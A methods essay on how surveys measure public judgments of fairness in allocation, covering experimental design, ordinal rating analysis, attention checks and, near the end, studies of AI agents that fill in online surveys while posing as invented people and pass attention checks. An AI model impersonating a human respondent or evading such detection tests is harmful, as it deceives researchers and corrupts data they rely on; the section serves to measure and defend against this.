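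One of the comparisons also changed more than the wording. In the life-saving case, some workers gave a new treatment that improved the odds of survival by 50%, while others removed a ventilator. Their choices could have differed because of the equipment.

Random variation can also show where people misjudge their own reasons. After the ten choices, workers rated how much each attribute had mattered to them, and they overestimated how much health had influenced their choices. But the design cannot show which allocation rule people would accept, because workers had to favour one person in every pair and were not told what either had received before.

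### Fairness measures as ranked lists

Some fairness rules apply to a whole ranking of applicants, and few respondents could judge them from a formula. Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, turned two of these rules into ranked lists of eight students, who would receive scholarships from $8,000 for first place down to $1,000 for last. Both rules are forms of statistical parity. NDKL (normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence) measures whether each group has its proportional share of the top places at every cutoff, and gives the highest places the most weight. ARP (attribute rank parity) measures whether each group ranks higher equally often across all pairs of students from different groups. On both measures, 0 is fair and 1 is unfair.

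The 480 American participants, recruited through Prolific, saw the students' grades, the proposed ranking and the total money for each group. They rated each ranking from 1 (not fair at all) to 6 (completely fair). The 12 conditions, with 40 people in each, combined three splits of the eight students (4 and 4, 6 and 2, or 2 and 6), similar or widely spread grades, and groups labelled either black and white or purple and yellow. Each condition included seven kinds of ranking, on which the two measures sometimes disagreed. In most of them, every student in one group had higher grades than every student in the other.

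People preferred rankings in order of grades, even when these failed both measures. With two groups of four, they favoured a list that put one whole group above the other and gave it $26,000 of the $36,000. They also liked a list in which grades were mixed between the groups, so that following grades satisfied both measures. When the groups were the same size, this mixed list did better than the one that separated them in all four conditions. When the higher-scoring group had only two members, the mixed list did better in only one of the four conditions, so there is little evidence that people valued balance once a list followed grades.

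Alkhathlan and colleagues also found that participants generally preferred rankings that did well on NDKL to rankings that did well on ARP. But the NDKL rankings often stayed closer to the order of grades. With equal groups, the two NDKL rankings put 3 and 6 pairs of students out of grade order, while the two ARP rankings put 7 and 8 pairs out of order. With groups of 6 and 2, one of the NDKL rankings simply listed students by grade. The researchers attribute the preference largely to this closeness to grade order. Testing the measures themselves would require rankings that depart equally far from it.

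The race labels affected some ratings. When six students had the higher grades and the grades were widely spread, 92% of participants rated the ranking by grade favourably if those six students were black, and 70% did if they were white. When a ranking moved two high-scoring students down the list, 18% approved if the two were white and 5% if they were black. These were the only significant differences between matching rankings, so they need to be tested again with more people. In the purple and yellow versions, ratings did not differ significantly depending on which colour was ahead.

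Participants didn't learn who had received scholarships in earlier years, so the experiment compares merit with parity. A preference for grades doesn't show what they would think of making up for unequal shares in the past.

### The housing case rebuilt

The housing case is the best to rebuild because past shares were its only reason to depart from an equal split. Mehrabi and colleagues combined three features in one plan, which a new design can vary separately: whether the text names race, whether the families who benefit are the ones who lost out, and how strongly the plan favours those families.

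Every version describes a town that gives out 100 subsidised houses a year. Last year 120 families from each of two groups applied, and officials gave 80 houses to one group and 20 to the other. An inquiry found that the officials had favoured the first group without good reason, but only in that year. This year 100 families from each group have applied, all with the same income, family size and current housing. The applicants from the favoured group are all new. Every family that was refused last year and has not reapplied has found a home elsewhere. A lottery within each group will choose the families.

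Respondents choose between giving 50 houses to each group and giving more to the group that lost out. Because 100 families apply in each group, the number of houses a group gets is also each family's percentage chance of getting one.

| Version | How the text describes the groups | This year's applicants from the group that lost out | Houses for that group and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group A and group B | Families refused last year | 60 and 40 |
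| 2 | Group A and group B | Families refused last year | 80 and 20 |
| 3 | Group A and group B | New families | 60 and 40 |
| 4 | Group A and group B | New families | 80 and 20 |
| 5 | White and black families | Families refused last year | 60 and 40 |
| 6 | White and black families | Families refused last year | 80 and 20 |
| 7 | White and black families | New families | 60 and 40 |
| 8 | White and black families | New families | 80 and 20 |

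Comparing versions 1–4 with versions 5–8 shows the effect of naming race. If support for the unequal plan falls when the text names race, people are objecting to something about race, or something they assume goes with it, beyond the principle of making up for past shares.

Comparing refused families (versions 1, 2, 5 and 6) with new ones (3, 4, 7 and 8) shows whether people want to repair a loss for those who suffered it. If people care only about group totals, which are all that the formula for statistical equity uses, they should support both kinds of family equally.

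Comparing the 60/40 plans with the 80/20 plans shows whether the size of the correction matters. The 80/20 plans bring each group's two-year total to 100 houses but cut the other families' chances from 50% to 20%. The 60/40 plans cut those chances only to 40% but leave the totals at 120 and 80. Higher support for the 60/40 plans would suggest that some people accept the aim but object to cutting the other families' chances as far as 20%.

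The design can also show combined effects, such as whether naming race matters less when the families who benefit are the ones officials refused. It can also test the simple rule that fits all four majorities in 2020: help as many people as possible, and otherwise give equal shares. Every plan here houses 100 families, so under that rule a majority should choose 50/50 in all eight versions.

The cause of the old imbalance is the same in every version. To find out whether people respond to a past wrong or only to past shares, a researcher could vary the cause too, by blaming a computer fault in half of the versions. That would double the number of versions to 16.

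Each respondent should read only one version, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. The number of respondents depends on the smallest difference worth finding. Suppose 40% support the unequal plan in one half of the versions and 50% in the other. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference (80% power), with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people in each half must be about

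n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the middle bracket measures how much individual answers vary. A slightly more exact formula gives about 390.

Each of the three main comparisons divides the whole sample in half, so 780 people are enough for all three, with about 98 reading each of the eight versions. Comparing just two of those versions would take 390 readers for each, and giving every version that many would take 3,120 people. Finding a combined effect of 10 points would also take roughly 3,120. A sample of 150, as in 2020, would put fewer than 20 people in each version. With 40 people per group, as in the scholarship experiment, only differences of about 30 points or more could be reliably detected on a yes-or-no question.

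### The cost of control

More control tends to make cases more artificial. In the town above, discrimination lasts exactly one year and has no lasting effect on anyone's income or housing. Real racial discrimination is seldom so brief or so harmless. The versions that name race while holding need equal best separate race from need, but they are also the hardest to believe.

Random profiles create similar problems. One pair in the survey by Hannan and colleagues included a 20-year-old doctor with two children and a criminal record who wanted a stipend for community college courses. A respondent may invent a story to make sense of such a person, and then the researcher no longer knows what the respondent is judging. The more background facts a researcher fixes, the less likely the result is to resemble any real case, a limit that Dafoe and colleagues call the plausibility constraint.

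Leaving details out is also risky, because readers of a case about "group A" may imagine a race anyway. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) question the common belief that adding context always reduces control, and note that researchers have little systematic evidence for deciding how much detail to include.

One way to deal with this is to ask respondents, after they have chosen, what they assumed about the families' incomes, how long the discrimination had lasted and who the groups were. If respondents who read the versions that name race assume the black families are poorer, despite being told that all incomes are equal, the comparison tests race and need together. The researcher can also repeat the most important comparison in a fuller, more realistic story. If naming race lowers support by 10 points in the bare version but not at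 all in the realistic one, the bare result is a poor guide to how people would judge an actual housing programme.

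## What does a fairness rating show that a forced choice does not?

Researchers can ask respondents to rate the fairness of each option in a scenario, to pick one option (a forced choice), or to do both, as Mehrabi and colleagues did. A rating shows whether a person finds an option acceptable, while a forced choice shows only which option the person prefers.

Suppose three groups of 100 people rate plans A and B on the 0–4 scale from the 2020 survey, where 3 means "somewhat fair" and 4 means "completely fair", and then choose between the plans.

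| Invented survey | Rated A 3 or 4 | Rated B 3 or 4 | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad acceptance | 96 | 90 | 70 | 30 |
| Two camps | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Broad rejection | 0 | 0 | 70 | 30 |

Three surveys of 100 people could each find that 70 choose plan A and 30 choose plan B, but have different fairness ratings. In the first, 60 people rate both plans "somewhat fair", 30 rate A one point higher than B, and 10 rate B one point higher than A. Nobody rates either plan unfair, so a government could adopt B without much protest. In the second, everyone rates the plan they chose fair and the other unfair, so adopting B would anger 70 people. In the third, people rate both plans unfair, so the government needs a new one.

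In the first survey, the forced choice adds information about the 60 people who rated A and B equally, of whom 40 choose A and 20 choose B. They may have a slight preference that a five-point scale is too coarse to record, or some may be guessing because they had to pick. A "no preference" button would help distinguish the two, but the 2020 survey had none.

### Why the numbers are only ranks

Fairness ratings form an ordinal scale, a set of ordered answers whose steps need not be equal in size. A researcher could renumber the answers 1 to 5 as 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information, as Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, but the average rating depends on which numbers are used.

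Suppose the five answers on a fairness scale are numbered 0 to 4. Everyone rates plan A 2, while half rate plan B 1 and half rate it 4, so the averages are 2 for A and 2.5 for B. Suppose also that the step from "somewhat unfair" to "neither fair nor unfair" matters more to people than any other, and the researcher renumbers the answers 0, 1, 3, 3.5 and 4. A's average rises to 3 and B's stays at 2.5, which puts A ahead even though nobody has changed their answer.

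An average also hides how far people disagree. Here are two sets of 100 invented ratings:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Polarisation | 45 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 45 | 2 |

The first plan leaves most people indifferent, and the second divides them into supporters and opponents. To catch such differences, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend comparing whole distributions before averages. In their invented example, students report feeling sad more often than Marines on average, but 30% of the Marines and only 20% of the students answer "always". Neither an average nor a test based on ranks describes that pattern properly. For fairness ratings, researchers can count how many people give each plan at least 1, at least 2, and so on. If one plan's count is at least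 as high as the other's at every cut-off and higher at one or more, its average rating is higher however the scale is numbered, as long as higher ratings get higher numbers.

### How averages produce false results

Liddell and Kruschke (2018) showed in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that treating ratings as measurements can lead researchers to find a difference that doesn't exist, miss one that does, or get the direction of a difference wrong.

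To see how, suppose each person's opinion of a plan is a point on a continuous line. An opinion below 0 produces a rating of 0, one between 0 and 1 produces a rating of 1, and so on, up to a rating of 4 for any opinion above 3. If opinions of each plan follow a bell curve, the average ratings are as follows.

| Plan | Average opinion | Spread of opinions (standard deviation) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
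| A | 3.0 | 1 | 3.32 |
| B | 3.0 | 2 | 2.97 |
| C | 3.3 | 2 | 3.13 |
| D | 3.7 | 2 | 3.32 |

On average, people think equally well of A and B, better of C, and much better of D. But A gets a higher rating than B or C, and the same rating as D. All three errors arise because nobody can give a rating above 4. The scale cuts off strong enthusiasm for a divisive plan but leaves room for strong dislike to pull the average down. A larger sample wouldn't correct this, and would make the false difference between A and B look more certain.

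In this example the steps on the scale are equal. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) write in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* that unequal steps add to the problem, as do answers that pile up at one end. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several questions does not help.

The practice is still common. Liddell and Kruschke checked three psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, the usual name for graded answers of this kind. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated it as measurement. Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction and found the same assumption in 319 of 527 statistical tests. Some researchers defend the practice for long questionnaires that combine many answers into one score. It has much less support for single questions, which most fairness surveys use.

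### Which analysis fits which answers

| What the researcher compares | Suitable analysis |
|---|---|
| Choices between two options in one scenario | Exact binomial test, also called a sign test |
| Two ratings by the same person | Sign test, or Wilcoxon signed-rank test |
| Ratings by separate groups of people | Mann-Whitney test |
| The same person's choices in two scenarios | McNemar's test |
| Ratings when several features vary | Cumulative probit model |

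For a single choice, the researcher works out how often chance would produce a result at least as lopsided if people were equally likely to pick either option. For 70 against 30, the answer is

2 × [C(100,70) + C(100,71) + … + C(100,100)] ÷ 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00008,

where C(100,70) is the number of ways to pick 70 people out of 100. The 2 in front allows for an equally large majority the other way. The majority for equal shares in the 2020 housing case, 91 against 59, gives about 0.01.

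The same test works when each person rates both plans. The researcher drops everyone who rated the plans equally and counts how many of the rest rated each plan higher. In the first invented survey, 30 people rated A higher and 10 rated B higher. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance in about 2 of every 1,000 surveys.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of each person's difference. Suppose five people rate A and B, and A's rating minus B's is +3, +2, +1, −1 and 0. The researcher drops the zero and ranks the rest by size, ignoring the signs. The two differences of one point share the ranks 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5, and the other two get 3 and 4. The ranks add up to 8.5 for A and 1.5 for B. The researcher then checks how often totals at least this uneven would occur if each difference were equally likely to be a plus or a minus. With only four differences left, they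 would occur often.

Many textbooks recommend this test for ordinal data, but Syiem and Velloso warn that subtracting ratings already treats them as measurements. The test counts a move from 0 to 2 as larger than a move from 3 to 4, but the order of the answers doesn't show that it is. The sign test avoids that assumption but ignores how strongly each person feels.

The Mann-Whitney test pools and ranks all the ratings, which makes sense only if each rating comes from a different person. It would suit the rebuilt housing survey, where each respondent reads one version, but not the 2020 survey, where each worker rated both solutions.

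Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) made a similar mistake in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*. They asked 85 people to each rate three versions of a cancer-detection system that differed in their accuracy for two racial groups. But they compared the ratings with independent t-tests, which assume that different people rated each version and that the steps on the rating scale are equal. The paper's significance levels could therefore overstate the evidence if people who like one version tend to dislike its rival, or understate it if some people give higher ratings to everything.

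McNemar's test compares one person's choices in two scenarios, and uses only the people who switched. Suppose 100 people choose between equality and equity in a loan case and a housing case:

| | Equity for houses | Equality for houses |
|---|---|---|
| Equity for loans | 35 | 25 |
| Equality for loans | 10 | 30 |

Of the 35 people who switched rules when the scenario changed, 25 moved from equity to equality and 10 moved the other way. An exact binomial test on those two numbers gives a p-value of about 0.017, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The test leaves out the 65 people who kept the same rule, because their answers don't show whether the change of scenario favoured either one. To run it, a researcher needs the counts for all four combinations of choices, not just the totals published for the 2020 survey.

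The cumulative probit model handles ratings without assuming equal steps. It assumes, as in the example of plans A to D, that each person has an opinion on a continuous line, but it estimates the cut-off points between the answers from the data. A 0–4 scale has four of these thresholds, τ₁ to τ₄. The probability of a rating k is

P(rating = k) = Φ(τₖ₊₁ − η) − Φ(τₖ − η).

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and η is how far a feature of the scenario, such as naming race, moves the average opinion. For the lowest rating the second term is 0, and for the highest the first term is 1. In an example from Bürkner and Vuorre, the thresholds are −1 and 1 and there is no shift, so the share of answers between them is 0.84 − 0.16, or 68%.

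The thresholds show the range of opinion each answer covers. If 10% of people in the basic version of a scenario answer "completely unfair" and 15% answer "somewhat unfair", the first two thresholds are about −1.28 and −0.67, the points that cut off the lowest 10% and 25% of the curve. If a change to the scenario raises opinion by 0.5, the share who call the plan unfair falls from 25% to about 12%. A wide gap between the top two thresholds would mean that "somewhat fair" covers a large range of opinion and that people reserve "completely fair" for exceptional plans.

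When each person gives several ratings, the researcher adds a term for how generously that person rates overall. When a plan divides opinion, the model must also let the spread of the curve vary, because only moving the curve up or down would repeat the mistakes in the table of plans A to D.

### What the scale itself does

Fairness surveys use many different scales, so their averages are hard to compare. Mehrabi and colleagues used five labelled points, from 0 to 4. Tong and colleagues used seven points, from "most unfair" to "most fair". Other common formats are a 0–6 scale and a slider from 1 to 9. An average of 4 is the best possible result on Mehrabi and colleagues' scale but the middle of Tong and colleagues' scale.

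A rating scale with more points allows finer distinctions. Someone who rates both plans "somewhat fair" on a five-point scale might give them 6 and 7 on a nine-point slider, which would reduce the number of ties. But the extra precision is useful only if these small differences reflect real differences in opinion. If the same person would answer 7 and 6 a week later, the difference between the ratings is mostly noise.

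Researchers can count how many people called a plan fair if every point on the rating scale has a label. When only the ends are labeled, each respondent decides where "unfair" stops, so a 4 out of 9 may mean slightly unfair to one person and slightly fair to another. The wording of the end labels can also change how people read the question. Someone who sees three options above a scale that ends in "most fair" may think they are being asked to pick the best of the three, in which case the rating doesn't show whether they find that option acceptable.

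A neutral midpoint means people with no opinion don't have to take a side. It also groups together those who see good arguments both ways, those who don't care and those who didn't understand the question. The six-point scale in the scholarship experiment by Alkhathlan and colleagues had no midpoint, so every participant had to lean one way. A scale with a midpoint and a separate "don't know" button avoids forcing an opinion and keeps confused respondents out of the middle.

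### Side by side or one at a time

People may also rank options differently depending on whether they see them together. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992), in *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*, had people imagine a dispute with a neighbour over money. One settlement gave the respondent $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each $500. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) report in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* that 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable when they compared the two. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher.

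That study also changed the answer format from a choice to a rating. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, kept the format the same and still found a reversal. He asked 116 students what they would pay for used music dictionaries. One had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other had 10,000 entries and was in perfect condition. Students who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries, but students who saw only one offered more, on average, for the one in perfect condition.

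Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. Similarly, people can tell at once that $500 each is equal, but they find it hard to judge $600 until they see that the alternative is $500.

Background information can give people a basis for comparison, as a second option does. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate an applicant from 0 to 10 based on her score in an unfamiliar exam. Among students who did not know the range of scores, the average rating was 5.1 for a score of 1,100 and only slightly higher, 5.8, for a score of 1,400. When students were told that these were the worst and best possible scores, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3.

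For the housing case, this suggests that equal shares may have an advantage when people see one plan at a time. A 50/50 split looks fair on its own, and it is easier to notice that it leaves the old gap in place when it appears beside a plan that closes the gap. However, respondents in the neighbour study were dividing money between themselves and someone else, and people may react differently when they have nothing to gain.

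Surveys of algorithms also differ in whether people see the options together. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, each person compared three ways of dividing loan money, while in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) showed each person only one kind of algorithm. A difference between their results could come partly from the format. Showing each person the options in turn falls between the two formats, because people remember the earlier option and compare the next one with it.

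When options do appear together, their order can matter. If 10 people in 100 always click the first option and the other 90 split evenly, the first option wins 55 to 45. Researchers can balance this out by showing each order to half the sample, as the loan experiments did with their three divisions. Comparing the two halves shows how large the effect was. Question order matters as well. Workers in the 2020 survey rated both solutions before choosing, and some may have chosen the one they had just rated higher to seem consistent.

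### Turning written reasons into evidence

Two people can give the same rating and make the same choice for different reasons, so surveys often ask respondents to explain their answers. To count the explanations, researchers code them, which means sorting them into categories. They read a sample of explanations, write a definition and an example for each category, and have at least two people code every explanation separately. The coders should not see which option the respondent chose, or they may read the expected reason into a vague explanation.

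In the student loan case, "C got no scholarship" would count as a reason about past shares, and "C can't pay the bill" as one about present need. "C needs more because the others already had help" fits both categories, so the coding rules must allow more than one code per answer. They also need a category for answers that give no reason, such as "it's fair". Such answers are likely when respondents must type something to get paid, as they had to in 2020.

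Researchers then check how often the coders agree. Suppose two coders read 100 reasons and decide whether each one mentions past shares. Both say yes to 20 and no to 60, and they disagree on the other 20, with each coder saying yes to 10 of them. They agree 80% of the time, but much of that could be luck. Each coder says yes to 30% of the answers, so by chance alone they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

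kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.52, the coders are probably reading the definition differently. They should discuss the disputed answers, rewrite the definition and test it on a new batch of answers.

People can misjudge their own motives, as some did in the survey by Hannan and colleagues, so even perfect agreement between coders shows only what respondents wrote. If many respondents mention past shares, the researcher can test whether those shares really affected their answers by removing the history from half of the scenarios and seeing whether support for equity falls.

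## Which answers should be discarded, and can checks still tell people from software?

Survey answers are worth analysing only if respondents read the scenario. Online respondents work unsupervised, and most earn the same whether or not they answer carefully, so researchers add checks and discard the answers of people who fail them. The 2020 survey had one check, at the end. One check is rarely enough, because every kind misses some careless people and flags some careful ones.

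| Check | Catches | Misses | May wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed answer ("choose 'somewhat unfair' here") | People who don't read the questions | People who skim for instructions | People whose attention lapsed once |
| Comprehension question ("how many houses did each group get last year?") | People who missed or misread the facts | People who find the number without thinking about it | Careful readers of an unclear text |
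| Minimum time | People who answer before they could have read the case | People who leave the page open and do something else | Fast readers |
| Repeated answers | People who click the same point every time | People who click at random | People who really find all the plans equally fair |
| Required text | People who type nonsense | People who paste in a chatbot's answer | People who write poorly |
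| Approval history | People whose earlier work employers refused | Careless people whom nobody refused | Newcomers |

Asking people whether they paid attention doesn't help much. For *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, researchers told 509 people to type a highlighted word, "fiSH", with the same capital letters, and excluded the 69 (14%) who got it wrong or left it blank. At the end, the researchers asked participants whether their data should be used, and nobody said no.

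Some careless people pass an attention check by luck. On a five-point question with one right answer, someone who clicks at random passes one time in five. So if 24 of 150 people fail, probably about 30 were clicking at random, and 6 of them are still in the data. With two such checks, only one random clicker in 25 would pass both.

How many people fail a check also depends on how hard it is. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, far more respondents passed two questions with absurd statements than passed a check on whether they had read the instructions. A low failure rate may therefore mean only that the check was easy.

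Employers on Mechanical Turk used to often filter workers by approval history, for example by restricting a task to those with 95% of their past work approved. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, tested that filter on workers in 2024. They mixed questions about phone use with sums such as 17 − 12 and statements such as "A person who has been diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad". In their pilot, the strictest marking of these items excluded about 80–85% of ordinary workers, whether or not the researchers had required 95% approval. It excluded almost none of the "master" workers, an elite group Amazon selected by its own criteria.

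The marking was harsh, since only the lowest of seven levels of agreement counted as correct for the cancer statement, and someone who chose the second lowest had probably read it. But the master workers passed under the same rule. Approval ratings were uninformative partly because academic researchers usually pay everyone who finishes, as *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026) points out, so a careless worker could keep a nearly perfect record.

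Researchers can also test whether people answer consistently. Shimoni and Axelrod asked each question twice in different words and compared the two answers. In *Learning to Pay Attention*, Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis (2026) found that software can spot inattentive people from their answers alone, but works best when many questions measure the same thing. A survey of four unrelated allocation cases offers little to compare, so researchers could repeat a case later with the two options in reverse order. A worker who always clicks the first option will then choose equality once and equity once.

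### Inattention and misunderstanding

A careful reader can still misunderstand a scenario. In the student loan case, they might think that students must repay scholarships. That reader would pass an instructed-answer check but fail a comprehension question, while someone who skipped the text might fail both.

If many attentive people get the same fact wrong, the researcher should rewrite the scenario. Discarding their answers would leave a sample of people who are good at reading survey questions, which is a poor basis for claims about public opinion. It is better to show people the text again after a wrong answer, let them retry, and record both attempts.

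Poor English can cause many survey respondents to misunderstand questions. The psychologist Leib Litman, co-founder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, studied Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of bad data that many researchers had blamed on bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that his team showed the account holders pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which Indians call a brinjal. Of the problem respondents, 96% gave the Indian name. In video interviews, the team met people abroad who spoke little English and took surveys for the money. Such people may try hard and still not understand a question about subsidised houses. They also don't belong in a survey of Americans, even if they understand the questions.

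### How discarding people can create a false result

An experiment assigns people to versions at random, so the groups should be alike apart from what they read. If the version affects who fails a check, discarding the people who fail makes the groups differ in other ways too.

Suppose 800 people take a housing survey. Half read about "group A and group B", and half read about white and black families. Naming race changes no one's opinion of a plan to give more houses to the group that lost out, and exactly half support the plan in each version. But naming race irritates some opponents, who rush through the rest of the survey and fail a check at the end.

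| | Groups A and B | Race named |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 200 | 200 |
| Opponents | 200 | 200 |
| Supporters who pass the check | 180 | 180 |
| Opponents who pass the check | 180 | 120 |
| Support among those who pass | 50% | 60% |

Naming race now seems to raise support by 10 points, although it changed nobody's mind. Equal failure rates in the two versions would not rule out this problem, because supporters might fail more often in one version and opponents in the other.

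The safest solution is to put the checks before the point where the versions differ and to exclude people only for failing those checks. A comprehension question about the plan itself has to come later. Researchers can use it to see how well people understood each version, but the main analysis should include everyone who passed the early checks.

Every worker in the 2020 survey read the same four cases, so discarding answers could not have created a false difference between randomly assigned groups. It could still have changed whose opinions were included. In both experiments by Shimoni and Axelrod, the master workers were over a decade older on average than the others, so recruiting only masters would have produced better data but a much older sample.

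Researchers reporting a survey should state how many people started, how many failed each check in each version, where the checks appeared, and whether they chose the exclusion rules before seeing the answers. They should also give the main result with and without the people who failed. Readers can make this comparison themselves with few published datasets, because most researchers remove those people before releasing the data. When Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis looked for public surveys that still included them, they could use only nine.

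### How much difference careless answers make

Suppose a share r of respondents pick between two options at random, and a share p of the attentive ones choose equity. Half of the random clickers will choose equity too, so the survey will show

observed support = (1 − r)p + r/2.

To find what attentive people think, solve for p:

p = (observed support − r/2) ÷ (1 − r).

If 20% of the workers in 2020 clicked at random, the 76.7% for equity in the loan case would be (0.767 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8, or about 83%, among those who paid attention, and the 29.3% in the college case would be about 24%. Random answers pull every result towards 50% but not past it, so apart from sampling luck they cannot reverse a majority.

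The 2020 counts also limit how many workers could have been clicking at random. About half of any random clickers would have chosen the equality picture, and only 16 people chose it. Even if all 16 were clicking at random, there would have been about 32 random clickers, or 21% of the sample. The number could be somewhat higher by chance, and some workers may have stopped reading after the pictures.

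Random answers are more harmful in an experiment because they make differences between versions harder to detect. If 20% of respondents click at random, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 8. Detecting it would then take about 1,200 people, compared with 780 if everyone paid attention.

Careless answers can distort a result more when they lean one way. The majority of 91 to 59 for equal numbers of houses would become a minority of 74 to 76 if 17 of the 150 workers changed sides. Overturning the college result would take 32 switches, and the loan result 41, so the housing majority is the weakest of the three. The questionnaire in the appendix lists the equality option first. If 17 people clicked it without reading the case and would have chosen equity had they read it, the published majority is wrong. If the researchers could only remove careless workers, without learning their real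 views, they would have to remove 33 from the equality side to reverse the result.

Some evidence suggests that bad answers are biased in one direction. Litman's problem respondents said yes more often than no, perhaps because a yes often qualifies people for more surveys. In a survey that asks for ratings, this habit could make every plan look fairer than people think it is.

### The dispute over AI respondents

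Chatbots could produce large numbers of answers that lean one way. The workers surveyed in 2020 answered before ChatGPT existed, so this risk applies to any repeat of their survey.

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025), a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that fills in whole questionnaires in the role of an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human. This is hard to dispute for attention checks, because they were meant to catch people who don't read the questions and the agent reads all of them.

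His experiment does not show how many such agents are taking surveys. To try to count them, a team led by Andrew Gordon of the recruitment platform Prolific recruited 5,200 people in 13 samples from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific's own detector flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses in 12 of the samples, but about 16% of the 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were mostly poor, like those of the simple scripts that have been a problem in surveys for years. When the researchers gave the survey to real chatbots, they did better than people on nearly every measure of quality.

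Prolific funded the study and sells access to respondents, so it gains from a low count. Westwood declined an invitation to take part. He objected that Prolific has not made the detector available to other researchers, so nobody outside the company can test it. In the company's own trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that humans had. But a detector that missed 1% of AI-completed surveys would still catch all 125 about 28% of the time, and the trial covered only five AI systems.

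Gordon also co-wrote a reply to Westwood. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he conflates three things: people who get a chatbot's help with some answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that maintain a platform account without human involvement. In their view, he demonstrated only the second, while his warning about the whole field depends on the third. An agent on a platform such as Prolific would need a believable account history and would have to escape the platform's monitoring. They also complain that he withheld his code, so others cannot check his results. Their reply dates from February 2026, before Prolific's study appeared, and does not answer his objection to the detector.

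Each side asks outsiders to trust something they cannot inspect. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, because they published their data and materials and measured how often their tests wrongly flag humans. They tried 12 tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that agents often failed but people rarely did. They then counted the respondents on seven platforms who failed at least one of the five.

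| Source of respondents | People | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0% |

Some humans fail the checks by mistake, and others may fail because they look up answers or paste in text, so the failure rate is not the same as the share of AI agents. At the in-person failure rate, about 5 of the 200 Prolific participants would have failed even if all were human and followed the instructions. Twelve failed, a difference that could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, 41 failed, when two or three would be expected.

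Zhang and colleagues found far more suspect respondents than Prolific did, but Mechanical Turk ranked worst by a wide margin in both studies. The difference may come from how each study defined a suspect answer, since a person who pastes text can fail one test and pass another. Prolific's study also included only people with high approval ratings.

The flagged answers were also skewed in one direction. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among respondents who failed a test and 1.04 among those who passed. Removing those who failed from the Mechanical Turk sample lowered its average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the average among people who answered in person. People who use AI for surveys have a reason to call it ethical, so the bias may be smaller for questions about houses or loans,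 but researchers can't assume it is zero or know its direction in advance.

The tests caught every agent that worked without human help and whose designer did not know the tests, but they never caught one that an expert had built with full knowledge of them. Running that agent cost $6.23 per survey, while the survey paid $1, so nobody would have used it to make money. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) find little reassurance in this because the cost of running AI agents has fallen quickly. Researchers will have to keep measuring failure rates and changing their tests.

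Suspicious patterns in answers are weaker evidence than tests that researchers have tried on known humans. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* is by researchers who had earlier suggested, from the timing of responses, that bots had entered one of their Prolific datasets. They now accept a critic's demonstration that timing was not enough to show this.

### People who ask a chatbot

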